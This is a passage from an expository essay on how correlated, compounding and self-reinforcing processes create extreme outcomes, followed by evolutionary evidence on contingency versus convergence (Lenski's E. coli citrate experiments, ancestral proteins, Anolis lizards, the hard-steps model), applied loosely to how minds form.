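Now suppose someone changes the setting of a magnet under the table before each session of 100 flips. Over many sessions the coin still comes up heads half the time, but flips in the same session tend to agree. If two flips agree 55% of the time instead of 50%, their correlation is 0.1, which is too small to notice by watching a few flips.

Count each head as +1 and each tail as −1, so that the sum is heads minus tails. If ρ is the correlation between any two flips,

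variance of the sum = *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ.

For 100 independent flips, the variance of heads minus tails is 100, so the standard deviation is 10. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of flips, the variance is 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, and the standard deviation rises to about 33. Seventy-five heads means 50 more heads than tails, which is now only one and a half standard deviations from the average. If we treat the total as a bell curve, the chance of 75 or more heads is about 6%, more than 200,000 times the chance for independent flips.

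More flips hardly help. The share of heads keeps a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points whether there are a thousand flips or a billion, because every flip in a session is subject to the same magnet. The number of independent flips that would give an equally steady average is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which is about nine for 100 flips and never more than ten. So a list of a hundred causes that shaped a mind may offer no more cancelling than a list of nine.

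The 6% is only an approximation, because the chance of an extreme result depends on how the shared cause works as well as on the correlation. Suppose that the magnet makes every flip land the same way in one session out of ten and does nothing in the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, and there is a 5% chance of 75 or more heads, nearly always because all 100 were heads. If instead each flip has a 32% chance of copying the same hidden flip, the correlation is still 0.1, but the chance of 75 or more heads is below 2%.

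A shared cause can even make results near the average very rare. The lecture notes *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) take the average of *n* independent bell-curve variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add a single term that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With *n* = 100, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the result is within 0.2 of either +1 or −1 about 95% of the time. The mean result is 0, but 0 is ten of those standard deviations from both +1 and −1. The hundred variables cancel, as Trapaucius would expect, so the added term decides the outcome. Kindness would behave like this if all of a mind's kind preferences depended on one feature, such as using its own brain to model others.

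### Influences that multiply

If a number starts at 1 and is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal chances, the mean result stays at 1 however many steps there are, because the average of 1.1 and 0.9 is 1. But the typical result shrinks, because one rise and one fall together multiply the number by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 steps, the median run has 50 of each and ends at 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. About 69% of runs end below 1, about 2% end above 5, and the highest possible result is about 13,800.

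If each step added or subtracted 0.1 instead, only about one run in 60,000 would end above 5. Percentage changes make extreme results more common because a 10% rise adds more to a run that has already grown. This is *compounding*, in which later influences multiply the effects of earlier ones. The highest tenth of the multiplying runs account for about 38% of the total across all of them.

The central limit theorem still applies, but to logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

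ln(*X*₁ × *X*₂ × … × *X*ₙ) = ln *X*₁ + ln *X*₂ + … + ln *X*ₙ.

So the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve, and the result itself is *lognormal*. Yamamoto and Yamazaki (2022), in *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound*, give this as the reason lognormal distributions are so common. In this example, one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2.7. A run one standard deviation above the mean on that scale ends at 1.65, a run two above ends at 4.5, and a run three above ends at about 12.

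A lognormal distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that as *x* grows, the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential *e*⁻ᶜˣ. Extreme results that a bell curve would practically rule out therefore remain a realistic possibility. Nair and colleagues contrast height with wealth. An average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and most men are within ten inches of that, but some people are thousands of times richer than others.

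The tail gets heavier still if something stops the number from falling too low. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* analyses a mechanism, proposed by Levy and Solomon, in which a minimum value turns the lognormal into a *power law*. If the steps of 1.1 and 0.9 continue indefinitely but the number can never drop below 1, the chance of finding it above some large *x* becomes roughly proportional to 1/*x*, so a result a hundred times as large is only about a hundred times as rare.

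The bell curve for logarithms is an approximation. According to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, it becomes accurate much sooner in the middle of the distribution than in the tails, where people most want to use it. Nair and colleagues also warn that researchers who discover heavy tails in a new field are often too enthusiastic. More careful statistics later overturned well-known claims about the internet and the power grid.

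Compounding also makes it hard to learn from a few cases. After 1,000 steps instead of 100, the mean is still 1, but the median is below 0.007, and fewer than one in a thousand runs account for half of the expected total. Someone who watched five runs would probably see all of them end below where they started and conclude that the process always leads to decline. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a simulation exercise for students, warns that the observed average will fluctuate as the number of trials grows and will approach the true average only when the sample includes enough of the rare runs. An observer who has seen only one run, as we have with the evolution of intelligent life, can't tell how much of the spread they are missing.

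### Feedback

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The model is called Pólya's urn after the mathematician George Pólya, who used it to study how infectious diseases spread.

The share of red balls settles in every run, but at a different value each time. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 100 draws, the number of reds is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. The chance of drawing red 75 times or more is therefore 26/101, or about 26%, compared with 3 in 10 million for the fair coin.

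Early draws matter most. The first one moves the share of red from a half to two-thirds or one-third, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. If the first three are red, the chance is 94%. A forecaster who can't usefully predict the final share at the start can therefore narrow it down quite soon. If 75 of the first 100 draws were red, the final share will probably be between 66% and 83%.

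What was in the urn at the beginning matters too. With *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the final share *x* has a probability density proportional to

*x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹.

If we start with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If we start with 50 of each, the final share will be between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Feedback makes the result unpredictable only when little is already in place as it begins. An instinct that evolution has already made strong may survive an upbringing that would reverse a weak one.

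Pemantle also notes that if we know the urn's final share will be, say, 70%, the draws look exactly like independent flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. So nobody can tell from the draws alone whether a chain of accidents produced the share or someone secretly fixed it in advance. A stable trait is therefore no evidence that the process was always going to produce it.

Changing the rule slightly can change this completely. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. The share of red then always ends up at one half, even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and one of the other, which Pemantle says many people find counterintuitive. So knowing that a process involves feedback isn't enough to predict that it will be contingent.

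However, the theorem concerns infinitely many draws. With 1,000 balls to one, an early lean toward red shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. Anyone who watched such an urn for the lifetime of the universe would think it had settled on the share set by its first few draws.

With stronger feedback, one outcome can take over completely. In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour. If it is instead proportional to the square of that number, then from some point on every draw is the same colour, according to a result that *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) credits to Rubin. We can be certain at the start that one colour will take over, but if the urn begins with one ball of each of two colours, we can't predict which one any better than chance. Economists call this sort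 of outcome *lock-in*.

### Chaos and forgetting

A process can also be unpredictable without any randomness. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376. If two people start with numbers that differ by one part in a billion, the gap between them doubles on average at each step, so after about 30 steps their numbers are unrelated. This rapid growth of tiny differences is called *chaos*. Although neither person can foresee the hundredth number, both can foresee the averages, because for almost any starting number, one-third of the numbers in the sequence fall below 0.25 in the long run and half fall below 0.5.

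Weather forecasts also lose their accuracy after about two weeks, the usual finding summarised in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024). Even large improvements in measurement add relatively little time. If errors doubled every two days, measuring everything twice as precisely would add two days to the forecast, and a thousandfold improvement would add about twenty. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gains are smaller still, because errors in small features such as gusts grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms, so each further improvement adds less time than the one before. If successive improvements added 7 days, then 3.5, then 1.75, and kept halving, the total would never exceed 14 days.

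The limit itself is somewhat uncertain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports using an AI weather model to adjust the starting conditions for past weather, after which the model could reproduce what happened for at least 33 days. This shows that suitable starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them before knowing the weather. Researchers also disagree about whether accurate AI weather models reproduce the growth of tiny errors at all, the subject of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). If a model smooths out small errors that the real atmosphere magnifies, its success over 33 days could overstate how predictable the atmosphere is.

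We can still predict that next July will be warmer than next January in London, because the tilt of the Earth produces that difference regardless of today's wind. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) similarly explains that climate models can project trends over decades because slow, predictable changes in the ocean, land and ice drive those trends. A climate forecast is coarser than a weather forecast and depends on different causes, so the weather forecast's errors don't carry over to it.

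Averages like these are predictable because the process forgets where it started. In a simple model, suppose that a dry day has a 20% chance of being followed by a wet one, and a wet day has a 30% chance of being followed by a dry one. If today is dry, the chance of rain in *n* days is

0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

If today is wet, the chance of a wet day n days from now is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ. The forecasts from a wet start and a dry start differ by 50 percentage points for tomorrow, but by only a tenth of a point for ten days from now, when both are almost exactly 40%. *Forgetting* means that a process loses all trace of its start in this way. The model is a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Burenev and colleagues call such a chain *ergodic* if it approaches the same long-run probabilities from every start. A chain of people who each learn from the previous person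 can also lose all trace of its start.

A process can end up somewhere unusual even if its starting point stops mattering. The 40% comes from the two transition probabilities, 20/(20 + 30), and if we change them, the long-run average changes too. In other processes the starting point keeps mattering. For example, if wet days were always followed by wet days and dry days by dry days, the first day's weather would last forever. A planet with two stable climates, one of them icy, might stay for millions of years in whichever one it fell into. We could then predict its long-run averages only if we knew which climate it was in.

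### How rare results happen

The central limit theorem describes results near the average and can be badly wrong about very unusual ones. *Random Linear Systems with Quadratic Constraints* (2024) illustrates this with a run of all heads. The chance of 100 heads in 100 fair flips is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but the bell curve gives a figure about 20 million times too high. Large deviation theory deals with such cases. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér began it in the 1930s to work out how insurance claims add up.

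Its central result is that the probability of an unusual average shrinks exponentially with the number of influences. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, works this out for fair coin flips. For large *n*, the chance that a share *r* of the flips are heads is roughly

P ≈ *e*⁻ⁿᴵ⁽ʳ⁾, where *I*(*r*) = ln 2 + *r* ln *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

The function *I* is zero at *r* = 1/2 and positive everywhere else, so any share other than 1/2 becomes exponentially unlikely. At *r* = 0.75, *I* is about 0.13. The exact probabilities are somewhat lower because the formula leaves out smaller corrections.

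| Fair flips | Result | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or more heads | 2% |
| 40 | 30 or more heads | 0.1% |
| 100 | 75 or more heads | 3 in 10 million |
| 200 | 150 or more heads | 4 in 10 trillion |

When independent influences add up, having more of them makes strange averages far rarer. This is the case that best supports Trapaucius. A shared cause removes this effect, because the probability of a strange result can't fall below the probability that the shared cause produces one.

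The theory also predicts what a rare result will look like. Suppose that 100 flips of a fair coin give 75 heads. In nearly all sequences with 75 heads, the heads are spread throughout, and the sequence looks like flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Given the 75 heads, the chance that any two chosen flips are both heads is 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for the biased coin. Only about one in two billion of these sequences starts with 50 heads in a row, as if the coin got stuck on heads and then behaved normally.

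Burenev and colleagues give the general rule. If we keep only those long sequences whose average has some unusual value, the influences in them behave approximately as if each came independently from a new distribution,

P*ₖ*(*x*) = *e*ᵏˣP(*x*) / E[*e*ᵏˣ],

where P(*x*) is the original distribution, E means the average over it, and *k* is whatever number gives the new distribution the unusual mean. For a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, choosing *k* = ln 3 makes heads three times as likely as tails, which is the coin biased to 0.75. Of all the ways to get the rare result, this is the least improbable, and it is so much less improbable than the others that it accounts for almost every case.

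Climate scientists use the same idea for extreme weather. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) estimates how often extreme heat waves occur, including ones too rare to show up in an ordinary simulation. The method runs many copies of a climate model, repeatedly duplicates the copies heading toward a heat wave and drops others, then corrects the probabilities for this selection. It can estimate how many years usually pass between such heat waves, but doesn't predict which year one will occur.

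The form of an extreme event can also be predictable. *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave* (2022) applies large deviation theory to the record-breaking heat, on the principle that a rare event happens in "the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". It cites earlier studies of a Russian heat wave and two cold spells, in Mongolia and North America, in which the real event resembled the extremes in a climate model. So we may be able to predict how often a strange outcome will occur and what it will look like, even if we can't predict when.

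How an extreme total arises depends on the tails of the distributions behind it. If two men have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably about six and a half feet tall, because height has light tails. Wealth has heavy tails, so if two people have a combined fortune of £100 million, one of them is probably very rich and the other isn't. Nair and colleagues call the first pattern a *conspiracy*, since many slightly unusual influences combine, and the second a *catastrophe*, since a single huge one accounts for nearly all of the total. Someone looking for early signs of a strange mind would look for many slightly unusual influences if the tails are light, and for one overwhelming cause if they are heavy.

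A result that is nearly impossible under a theory is usually a reason to doubt the theory's assumptions. Suppose we thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a coin was biased to land heads 75% of the time, and that otherwise it was fair. Seventy-five heads in 100 flips are about 480,000 times as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one, so after seeing them, we should put the odds that the coin is biased at about 480 to 1. If someone calculates that a strange mind has a probability of 3 in 10 million and then meets one, they should first check whether the influences were independent.

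### Questions to ask of a real process

Anyone applying these results to a mind has to find out how its causes combine, including whether they are independent. The successive training stages of an AI system may look like separate influences, but they all act on the same network, and one company may have chosen the data for all of them. Similarly, a child's genes, home and school may seem separate, but the parents supply the first two and choose the third. It helps to ask which single change would alter many of the causes at once, and how likely that change is.

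A cause that adds changes a trait by the same amount in every individual, while a cause that multiplies changes it more in individuals who already have a lot of it. If the mean across many individuals is far above the median, causes that multiply are one likely explanation. A small sample from such a population will probably miss the most extreme cases.

Feedback occurs when a trait affects what happens to the mind next, as when a friendly child attracts friends who make the child friendlier. The early stages then deserve most of a forecaster's attention, and watching them may be better than making a confident prediction beforehand. Any opposing influence also matters, because even a weak one can change where the process ends up.

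Starting a process from several very different points and comparing the results is a direct test of whether the effect of the starting point fades. If the results are similar, a forecaster can ignore the starting point and concentrate on the forces still at work. If they differ, the effect may be permanent, or it may be fading too slowly for anyone to see, as in the urn that adds 1,000 balls of one colour for every ball of the other.

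## Evidence from evolution: what repeats and what does not

In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve a second time, even in a million replays, and he thought nobody could ever do the experiment. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with bacteria, and their experiments are the best evidence we have about whether selection produces the same results when it starts again.

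Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, gave the best-known answer to Gould in *Life's Solution* (2003). He thinks evolution reaches the same few designs by many routes, because only a few work well. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 separate times. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he adds that bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved rotating motors for swimming. Some people who share his view expect life on Earth-like planets to look much like life here.

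The philosopher John Beatty pointed out in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould described two different experiments. In one, the replay starts from exactly the same conditions, so any difference in the outcome comes from chance, such as which mutation happens first. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the start and the effects spread. So "contingency" can mean that an outcome is unpredictable or that it depends on history, and an outcome can have one of these properties without the other. A lottery draw is unpredictable but doesn't depend on last week's numbers, while most people's surnames depend entirely on history and are easy to predict.

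Biologists can test for both repetition and contingency in evolution. They can start several identical populations in identical conditions, or give populations different histories and then move them all to the same new environment. If they have kept frozen ancestors, they can also restart a population from different points in its past. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, surveyed 51 studies that used these designs on 17 species and found both repetition and contingency throughout.

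### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski started the most thoroughly studied of these experiments in 1988, with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that came from a single clone. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, about as many as our ancestors went through in the last 1.6 million years.

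The 12 populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them became much better at competing for glucose, grew faster, and had larger cells. Helpful mutations turned up in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same place. But half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the 12 differ considerably in how well they grow on foods other than glucose.

The biggest difference between the populations is in their use of citrate. The growth medium contains plenty of it, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to do so, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 has done so. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that Lenski at first thought all the populations were on the same path, but changed his mind when the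 citrate users appeared. If the experiment had ended at 30,000 generations, it would have produced 15 years of evidence for convergence and no sign that one population would begin to feed on citrate.

We also can't estimate precisely how often this would happen from one success in 12. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%.

### Replaying the citrate story

The long wait might have been for a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask. Or citrate use might need several mutations, with the earlier ones making it more likely to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9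 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from generation 20,000 onward did evolve the ability, though rarely. So by then at least one earlier mutation had made it more likely.

The final step was a copying error. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing in citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that the error had duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of this gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

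The steps before it were less direct. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have helped the original ancestor slightly. But early in the experiment, other mutations were improving glucose use so much that bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted a citrate user. After those mutations had spread, citrate use was harmful. Later the bacteria adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of glucose, which made citrate use slightly helpful again. By then big improvements in glucose use had become rare, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

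Even someone who knew all this at generation 10,000 couldn't have predicted the result by asking whether citrate was a good food, because the trait's usefulness depended on the rest of the genome and its survival on what the competitors were doing at the time.

Later evolution was partly repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020) describes how researchers let citrate users evolve for another 2,500 generations, during which separate populations acquired many parallel mutations. An unlikely event can therefore lead to fairly predictable adjustment.

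The population also contained bacteria that didn't use citrate, which died out after living alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested whether the citrate users had outcompeted them. They used frozen samples to restart the mixed population 20 times from each of two earlier points. The bacteria that didn't use citrate survived in every replay, and they could reinvade the population even after their extinction. The researchers concluded that the cause was probably a rare laboratory accident rather than competition, which would have been very hard to rule out without the frozen samples.

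### Was citrate use ever difficult?

Some microbiologists think Lenski's group overstated the role of history. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli* (2016), Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew the bacteria with citrate and little or no other food. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, with the same kinds of mutations as in Lenski's flask. They concluded that the trait had seemed rare because of the conditions in Lenski's experiment. Minnich and Hovde defended this interpretation again in 2025.

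In the 2018 review, Blount and colleagues replied that obtaining these mutants had required prolonged, intense selection for that one trait. Lenski's flasks contained glucose, so a bacterium there could do well without using citrate. The 2008 replays had tested early and late bacteria under the same conditions, so the conditions couldn't explain why only the late ones succeeded.

Both groups seem to be right about their own experiments. If citrate is nearly the only food, we can safely forecast that *E. coli* will evolve to use it. If glucose is also present, the forecast fails in 11 flasks out of 12. The first environment is a strong filter for citrate use and the second is a weak one, so the same trait can be almost inevitable or highly contingent, depending on how directly selection rewards it.

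This should make us cautious about calling any trait contingent without naming the conditions. It also weakens the common argument that a trait is likely to evolve because it is useful. Citrate use was very beneficial in Lenski's flasks once it worked well, and it required only a few mutations, but most populations went without it for tens of thousands of generations.

### Similar genes, different mutations

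Twelve populations are too few to show how often particular mutations repeat. Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues used 115 in *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012). They kept populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestor, at a stressful 42.2°C for 2,000 generations, then sequenced one bacterium from each. They found 1,331 mutations, an average of about 11.6 per bacterium. Few mutations appeared in exactly the same form in more than one population, but many affected the same genes, or groups of genes that work together.

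This was far more repetition than chance would produce. *E. coli* has roughly 4,000 genes. If 11 or 12 mutations occurred at random in each of two bacteria, only about one pair in 30 would share a mutated gene. A forecaster who knew how heat affects the cell could have named some of the likely genes, but would have had little chance of naming the specific mutations.

The populations mostly adapted to heat through one of two genetic routes. The routes worked about equally well in the heat, but they affected how the strains later adapted to cold. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) reports an experiment in which ten of the heat-adapted strains, representing both routes, evolved at 19°C. How well the resulting populations did depended on which strain they came from, and strains with different histories adapted through different sets of genes.

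History matters in this way because a mutation's effect can depend on other mutations, which biologists call *epistasis*. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that without epistasis, earlier mutations would have no bearing on later ones. The researchers studied 24 populations that had evolved for 8,000 generations with lactose available. In 16 of them, a common and useful mutation had permanently switched on the genes for digesting lactose. The other eight lacked it, although it arises so often that it should have spread in all 24. When the researchers added the mutation to those eight, it no longer helped, because they had already become just as fit by another route.

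Sometimes, however, a new environment removes most of the differences in fitness that past evolution produced. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each clone, and fed them a different sugar, maltose. At first, some populations used maltose much better than others. After 1,000 generations, most of these differences in fitness had disappeared. Traces of different histories often remain in the genes, even when fitness becomes similar.

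### Proteins that could have existed

Experiments on bacteria cover a few decades at most. Joseph Thornton's group looks much further back by reconstructing ancient proteins. They compare versions of a protein in living species, infer the sequence their common ancestor probably had, and make that protein in the laboratory. They can then test the changes that occurred during evolution, along with others that might have occurred instead.

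One of these proteins attaches to DNA and helps hormones control genes. Its descendants evolved to attach to a different DNA sequence. For *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein* (2017), Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Thornton varied four important positions in the ancestor. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. Hundreds of them worked with the new DNA sequence at least as well as the combination that evolved.

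Klurl and Trapaucius could both cite this result. Well under 1% of the combinations worked, so a random one would almost certainly have failed. But hundreds did work, and any one of them would have been enough. All of them depended on earlier mutations that did not improve the new function, so selection for that function could not have established those mutations. The researchers concluded that a different solution would probably have evolved from another protein with the same original function.

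In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021), the group and its collaborators then took ancestral proteins of different ages from another family and selected them for the ability to bind particular partners. When the starting proteins were distant relatives, the evolved versions shared almost no mutations, even though the selection was strong and identical. Chance mattered because many sets of mutations could produce the required binding at any one time, and history mattered because those sets kept changing.

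In *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution* (2022), Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Thornton measured how quickly the effects of mutations change. They tested every possible single amino-acid change in a series of related proteins spanning 700 million years. A mutation's effect in an early protein was a good guide to its effect in a slightly later one, but a worse guide to its effect in much later ones. For most mutations, predictability faded at a fairly steady rate. As an invented example, if the correlation halved every 100 million years, it would fall to 12.5% of its initial value after 300 million years and below 1% after 700 million. We could then say quite accurately how soon our forecasts would become useless, even though we couldn't say what a given mutation would do in the distant future.

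### Lizards, woodpeckers and elephants

The *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico are a rough natural counterpart to these experiments. On each island they have evolved into several specialised types. Those that live low on tree trunks have long legs and run fast, while those that live on twigs have short legs and move slowly. Twig lizards from different islands look much alike, but DNA comparisons by Jonathan Losos and colleagues (1998) indicate that most of the types evolved separately on each island.

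The lizards don't match completely from island to island. Biologists recognise six main types, but Jamaica has only four of them and Puerto Rico five. Some islands also have species with no equivalent elsewhere. So someone who knew only Cuba's lizards could make good guesses about Hispaniola's, but would wrongly expect a grass-dwelling specialist on Jamaica.

These lizards probably converged partly because they are close relatives. They started with similar bodies, genes and ways of developing, so they were likely to respond to the same problem in the same way. The clearest trend Blount and colleagues identify in otherwise murky evidence is that close relatives converge more often than distant ones. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a Madagascan lemur, are distant relatives that both find grubs inside wood and pull them out, but the woodpecker uses its beak and a long, bristly tongue, while the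 aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. A forecast that some animal would eat the grubs would have been right in both cases, but a forecast that it would use a beak would have been wrong for the aye-aye.

Biologists can't easily tell how common convergence is, because they notice the cases where it happened. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions and didn't evolve them. Other forms evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its kiwis, giant flightless moas and flightless parrots were not simply copies of the missing mammals. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says that collecting more examples of either kind is no longer useful and that biologists now want to know why convergence happens in some cases but not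 others.

### Hard steps

None of these replays includes the origin of intelligence, for which we have one example. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of that example that intelligent life is very rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligence were close to the lifetime of a star. If it usually needed much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. But if it usually needs far longer, most planets will never produce intelligence, and the few that do will probably produce it fairly late, as happened on Earth.

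He suggested that evolution has to pass through one or more *hard steps*, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. Surprisingly, on the few planets where every step happens in time, the model implies that the steps take about equally long on average, even if some are much less probable than others. Suppose a contestant has one hour to get through three locked doors, one after another, by guessing codes. The doors would take 10, 100 and 1,000 hours on average, so the chance of getting through all three is about one in six million. But in the games where the contestant succeeds, each door takes about 15 minutes on average, even the 1,000-hour one, and about 15 minutes remain at the end.

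This happens because a very unlikely success is about equally likely at any moment in the hour. Three successes are therefore like three random points on a line, and these divide the line into four parts with the same average length. In general, if *n* hard steps all occur within a habitable period *T*, the expected time of step number *m* is

*mT* / (*n* + 1).

So the timing of the steps is almost no guide to how hard each one was. This is another case where a rare result takes a predictable form, as in large deviation theory.

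Humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, which would fit a single hard step if the Earth stayed habitable for all of it. But later research suggests the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, puts our arrival at 80% of the habitable period, which fits four steps. He then allows for the long delays that some steps caused. For example, microbes began producing oxygen hundreds of millions of years before it built up in the air, and complex life couldn't evolve until then. If such delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to two or three steps.

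### A planet that wasn't ready

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) think humans appeared late because the Earth took so long to become suitable for them, an explanation that requires no hard steps (*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*). People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere seems to have reached that level reliably only around 400 million years ago. For more than 90% of the Earth's history, then, humans could not have lived here, however easily they might have evolved.

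They also question the usual reason for thinking that certain steps were hard, which is that each happened only once. The steps most often proposed are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Other examples of these steps may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. One lineage of complex cells turned a captured bacterium into a permanent means of photosynthesis more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought it was the only one, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had separately done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of this amoeba are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them.

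A successful first example can also prevent a second. The first microbes to make oxygen may have filled all the available niches before any rivals evolved. The oxygen they released also destroyed the conditions in which life first arose, so the origin of life would be unlikely to repeat today even if it was easy then.

The dates of the five candidate hard steps are a little too evenly spaced to be good evidence for the hard-steps model. Their average spacing is close to what the model predicts. They are about 0.84 billion years apart, and the prediction is 0.93 if five hard steps fell within a habitable period of 5.6 billion years. But the model predicts even spacing only on average, and in any one history the gaps should be as irregular as those between random points. The longest gap between these candidates is only two to three times the shortest, and four random gaps would be that similar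 only about 3% to 10% of the time. Perhaps people preferred candidates that were well spread out, or perhaps slow changes in the environment controlled the timing.

The environmental explanation accounts for the absence of humans a billion years ago, but it doesn't explain why we appeared some 400 million years after oxygen had risen high enough. Watson sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years, so he still counts our origin as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues answer that many parts of human intelligence, such as tool use and problem-solving, exist in other animals, and that our ancestors may have driven similar species to extinction. They claim only to have found a reasonable alternative to hard steps, not to have disproved them. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) continues the argument by considering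 the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks.

Astronomers may be able to test the two views by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. Watson considers oxygen-producing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step, so he expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be extremely rare. If there are no hard steps, these atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Astronomers would also have to rule out sources of oxygen other than life.

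Until then, we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence was likely to evolve. We would find ourselves on a planet where it evolved, whether that happens on one habitable planet in two or one in a trillion.

### How precise the forecast is, and how far ahead it looks

The experiments and the lizards are more informative because we can compare several cases. Whether the outcome repeated across them depends on how precisely we describe it.

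| Case | Mostly the same | Often different |
|---|---|---|
| Lenski's 12 populations | Better growth on glucose, larger cells, many of the genes involved | Exact mutations, growth on other foods, use of citrate |
| 115 populations in the heat | Adaptation to heat, some of the genes involved | Exact mutations, which of two main routes they took |
| Ancient proteins | The function selected for | The sequence that performs it |
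| *Anolis* lizards on four islands | Body shapes suited to trunks or twigs | Which types are present, unusual extra species |

Part of this pattern would appear even if evolution had no tendency to repeat itself. There are many more possible mutations than genes, so by chance two populations will have mutations in the same gene more often than they will have the same mutation. The heat experiment is impressive because its populations had mutations in the same genes far more often than chance would predict.

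A broad description is usually safer than a detailed one, but there are exceptions. In the virus experiment in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013), different histories affected the viruses' genes but not their measurable traits, as the table would suggest. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) reports nearly the reverse. Bacteria spent 1,000 generations in one of four environments, then another 1,000 in a new one. Their final growth and fitness depended on the earlier environment, but which genes changed in the second stage did not.

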